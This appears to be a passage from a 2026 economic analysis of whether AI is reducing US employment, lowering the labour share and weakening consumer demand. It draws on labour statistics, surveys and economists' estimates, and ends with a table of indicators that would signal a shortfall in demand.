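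Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". He cited an unemployment rate of 4.2% in June, and found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Anthropic's model Claude automates (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He thinks this is because AI's abilities are still uneven and no occupation consists entirely of tasks Claude handles. McCrory works for a company that sells AI, but he was contradicting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

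McCrory and the payroll study could both be right. Unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. Young people also hold a small share of the jobs in most occupations. If 22- to 25-year-olds would normally hold one in twelve of the jobs exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall in their employment would reduce the total number of those jobs by only about 1.6%.

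Companies have also announced few layoffs that they blame on AI. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. This leaves out posts that firms never advertised. Goldman's model put AI's net effect in June 2026 at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries. The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres has gained 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than its usual trend would have produced, though that work ends when the buildings are complete.

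Most firms report that AI has not affected their employment. In a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives also reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years.

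Hiring has nevertheless been weak outside health care and social assistance. Private employers in other sectors added only about 1,000 jobs in the two years to August 2026, according to AI, Work and the Economy's *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), a tracker run by Stella Wilson and partly written by an AI model. Care is one of the labour-intensive services that Milanovic expects to survive automation, but an ageing population would also increase employment there.

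Larger job losses may come later. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, and finds that companies have usually waited for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the losses will come in a recession, when it is hardest to tell which ones AI caused.

The unemployment rate would be a poor early warning. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A better sign would be if the gap in the payroll data spread from young workers to experienced ones, who earn and spend more.

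Many economists are more worried about the future than these figures would suggest. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement saying that institutions "must act now". The Stanford laboratory that publishes the payroll study organised the statement, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence statement says that AI may become far more powerful within ten years and could bring large-scale job losses as well as big gains in living standards. It contains no data on jobs, wages or spending, so the signatures are evidence of what experts fear rather than of what has happened.

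### The labour share and the wage bill

In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the Commerce Department's figures, which cover the whole economy, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits come to less than half of national income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

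The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay including benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation. Hours worked also rose by 0.2%, so total pay rose by about 0.9% after inflation, while output rose by 2.6%. Workers as a group could therefore buy more than a year earlier, but a smaller share of what firms made.

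Average hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November, while inflation was 3.7%. This wage measure leaves out benefits and irregular bonuses, so the growth in total pay may have gone largely to better-paid employees. The Bureau's figures for total pay do not show how much each income group received.

AI is only one possible reason for the fall in the labour share, which had already dropped sharply in the 2000s, long before generative AI. Economists have blamed that earlier fall on labour-intensive work moving abroad, weaker trade unions, and the growth of large firms with high profit margins. Bivens adds that supply shortages after the pandemic let companies raise their prices, and the profit share of non-financial corporations rose by about five percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023. Workers then won back two of those points in 2024 and 2025, while firms were adopting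 AI.

In 2026 profits again grew faster than labour costs. Non-financial corporations earned 18.7% more profit per unit of output in the third quarter than a year earlier, while their labour cost per unit fell 0.8%. On Wilson's tracker, the labour share fell 3.3 points over the past year on an index where 2017 is 100, which is nearly two percentage points of output.

If the whole 2.2% time saving found in the survey had become extra output and none of it had gone into pay, AI would have lowered the labour share by about 1.2 percentage points. That is less than the fall in the past year alone, and about a third of the fall since 2017. Workers probably received some of the gain, which would make the effect smaller.

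But AI can also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. When a chip designer sells a processor for several times what it cost to make, the profit enters national income and the labour share falls, even if every customer keeps all its staff. High oil prices could have a similar effect, since the United States produces a lot of oil with few workers. No official statistics separate these causes.

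### Who does the spending

Imas assumes that workers spend 90% of an extra dollar and owners spend 20%. Measurements support the direction of this difference more clearly than its size. Tullio Jappelli and Luigi Pistaferri studied a 2010 survey in which Italian households said they would spend, on average, 48% of an unexpected payment equal to a month's income. Households with little money in hand expected to spend a considerably larger share than rich ones.

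Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi used Swedish records to study how people's spending changed when their shares rose in value. The less wealthy half of households spent about 23% of the gain, and the wealthiest 30% spent about 3%. All groups spent a larger part of their dividends than of gains on shares they still held. The study compares poorer and richer shareholders, so it does not directly measure the difference in spending between workers and owners.

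Bivens uses a standard estimate that Americans spend about two cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. This figure and Imas's 20% measure different things. Bivens puts American share prices at about 40 times company earnings. If a company's yearly profit rises by $1 and that ratio holds, its shares become worth $40 more, and shareholders would spend about 80 cents more a year. At 30 times earnings, they would spend 60 cents more. While share prices are this high, shareholders may therefore spend nearly as much of an extra dollar of profit as workers would have spent of a dollar in wages.

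The share of spending by each income group is harder to establish. Citrini claims that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, but in the government's household survey the whole top fifth accounted for only about two-fifths in 2023. Rich households are difficult to survey, so the true share for the top tenth could lie between Citrini's figure and the survey's. The official monthly total for consumer spending doesn't separate income groups, and breakdowns appear much later. Spending by households that live on wages could therefore fall for some time before official data showed it, if richer households were spending more.

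### How much demand depends on the AI boom

Bivens examined the claim that AI was keeping the American economy out of recession in 2025. Investment in data centres, power, computing equipment, software and research added about 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. The 0.35-point increase overstates the effect on American output, because perhaps a third or more of the equipment came from abroad. Business investment outside these categories was shrinking.

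Bivens also estimated how a fall in share prices would affect household spending. If the ratio of prices to earnings dropped from 40 to 30, households would lose about $10 trillion. If they cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion less a year, or 0.65% of GDP. Adding the effects of investment and share prices, and rounding up generously, he thought AI might account for close to one percentage point of growth. He concluded that AI was not yet keeping the economy out of recession, but that its support could vanish quickly.

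Goldman estimates that AI hardware investment in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. If a third of that is spent on imports, the remaining 1.4% of GDP is new demand for American output since 2022.

On Imas's assumptions, the extra hardware investment would offset the consumption lost if two percentage points of national income moved from pay to profit. Each point would remove 0.7% of GDP from consumption, before any further rounds of spending. If owners instead spent 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit, each point would remove only 0.1% of GDP. Both calculations leave out the benefit of cheaper goods, but they show how a real loss of workers' spending could have little effect on total demand while the AI boom lasts.

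If the boom ended, both supports would weaken together. Companies would order less equipment, and shareholders would spend less as share prices fell. The result could look like the slump that Citrini describes even if AI had replaced hardly anyone. Before the largest rise in AI spending, Bivens found little sign that a crash would spread through the banks as the 2008 crash did, because companies had mostly paid for AI out of their profits.

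### Signs that would distinguish a demand shortfall

If automation were already taking away too many customers, several economic statistics would start to move together:

| Figure | Reading in late 2026 | What a shortfall would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay after inflation | Up about 0.9% in a year | Reduce it while output per hour rises |
| Jobs in shops, leisure and hospitality | Down 37,000 in November | Reduce them for many months |
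| Inflation | 3.7% | Push it below the central bank's 2% target |
| Yield on 30-year government bonds | About 5.7% in October, a 24-year high | Push it down |

Only the jobs figure is evidence of a shortfall, and it is weak evidence because it covers one month. Hotels and shops may have struggled to hire, since the labour force was shrinking, or they may have replaced staff with machines without losing any customers.

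High inflation and high interest rates fit the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's model, in which firms borrow to install machines, better than they fit the collapse Imas describes. They aren't clear evidence for the model, because oil prices above $100 a barrel in October and investors' worries about government debt could also explain them.

Total pay after inflation is likely to give the earliest warning of weaker consumer spending, because workers lose income before shops lose sales. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figures needed to calculate it every quarter. A fall alone would not show that AI was responsible, since higher oil prices can also make wages buy less. The evidence that AI was the cause would be much stronger if pay fell while output per hour rose, the losses were concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, and consumer spending then fell before investment in data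 centres did.
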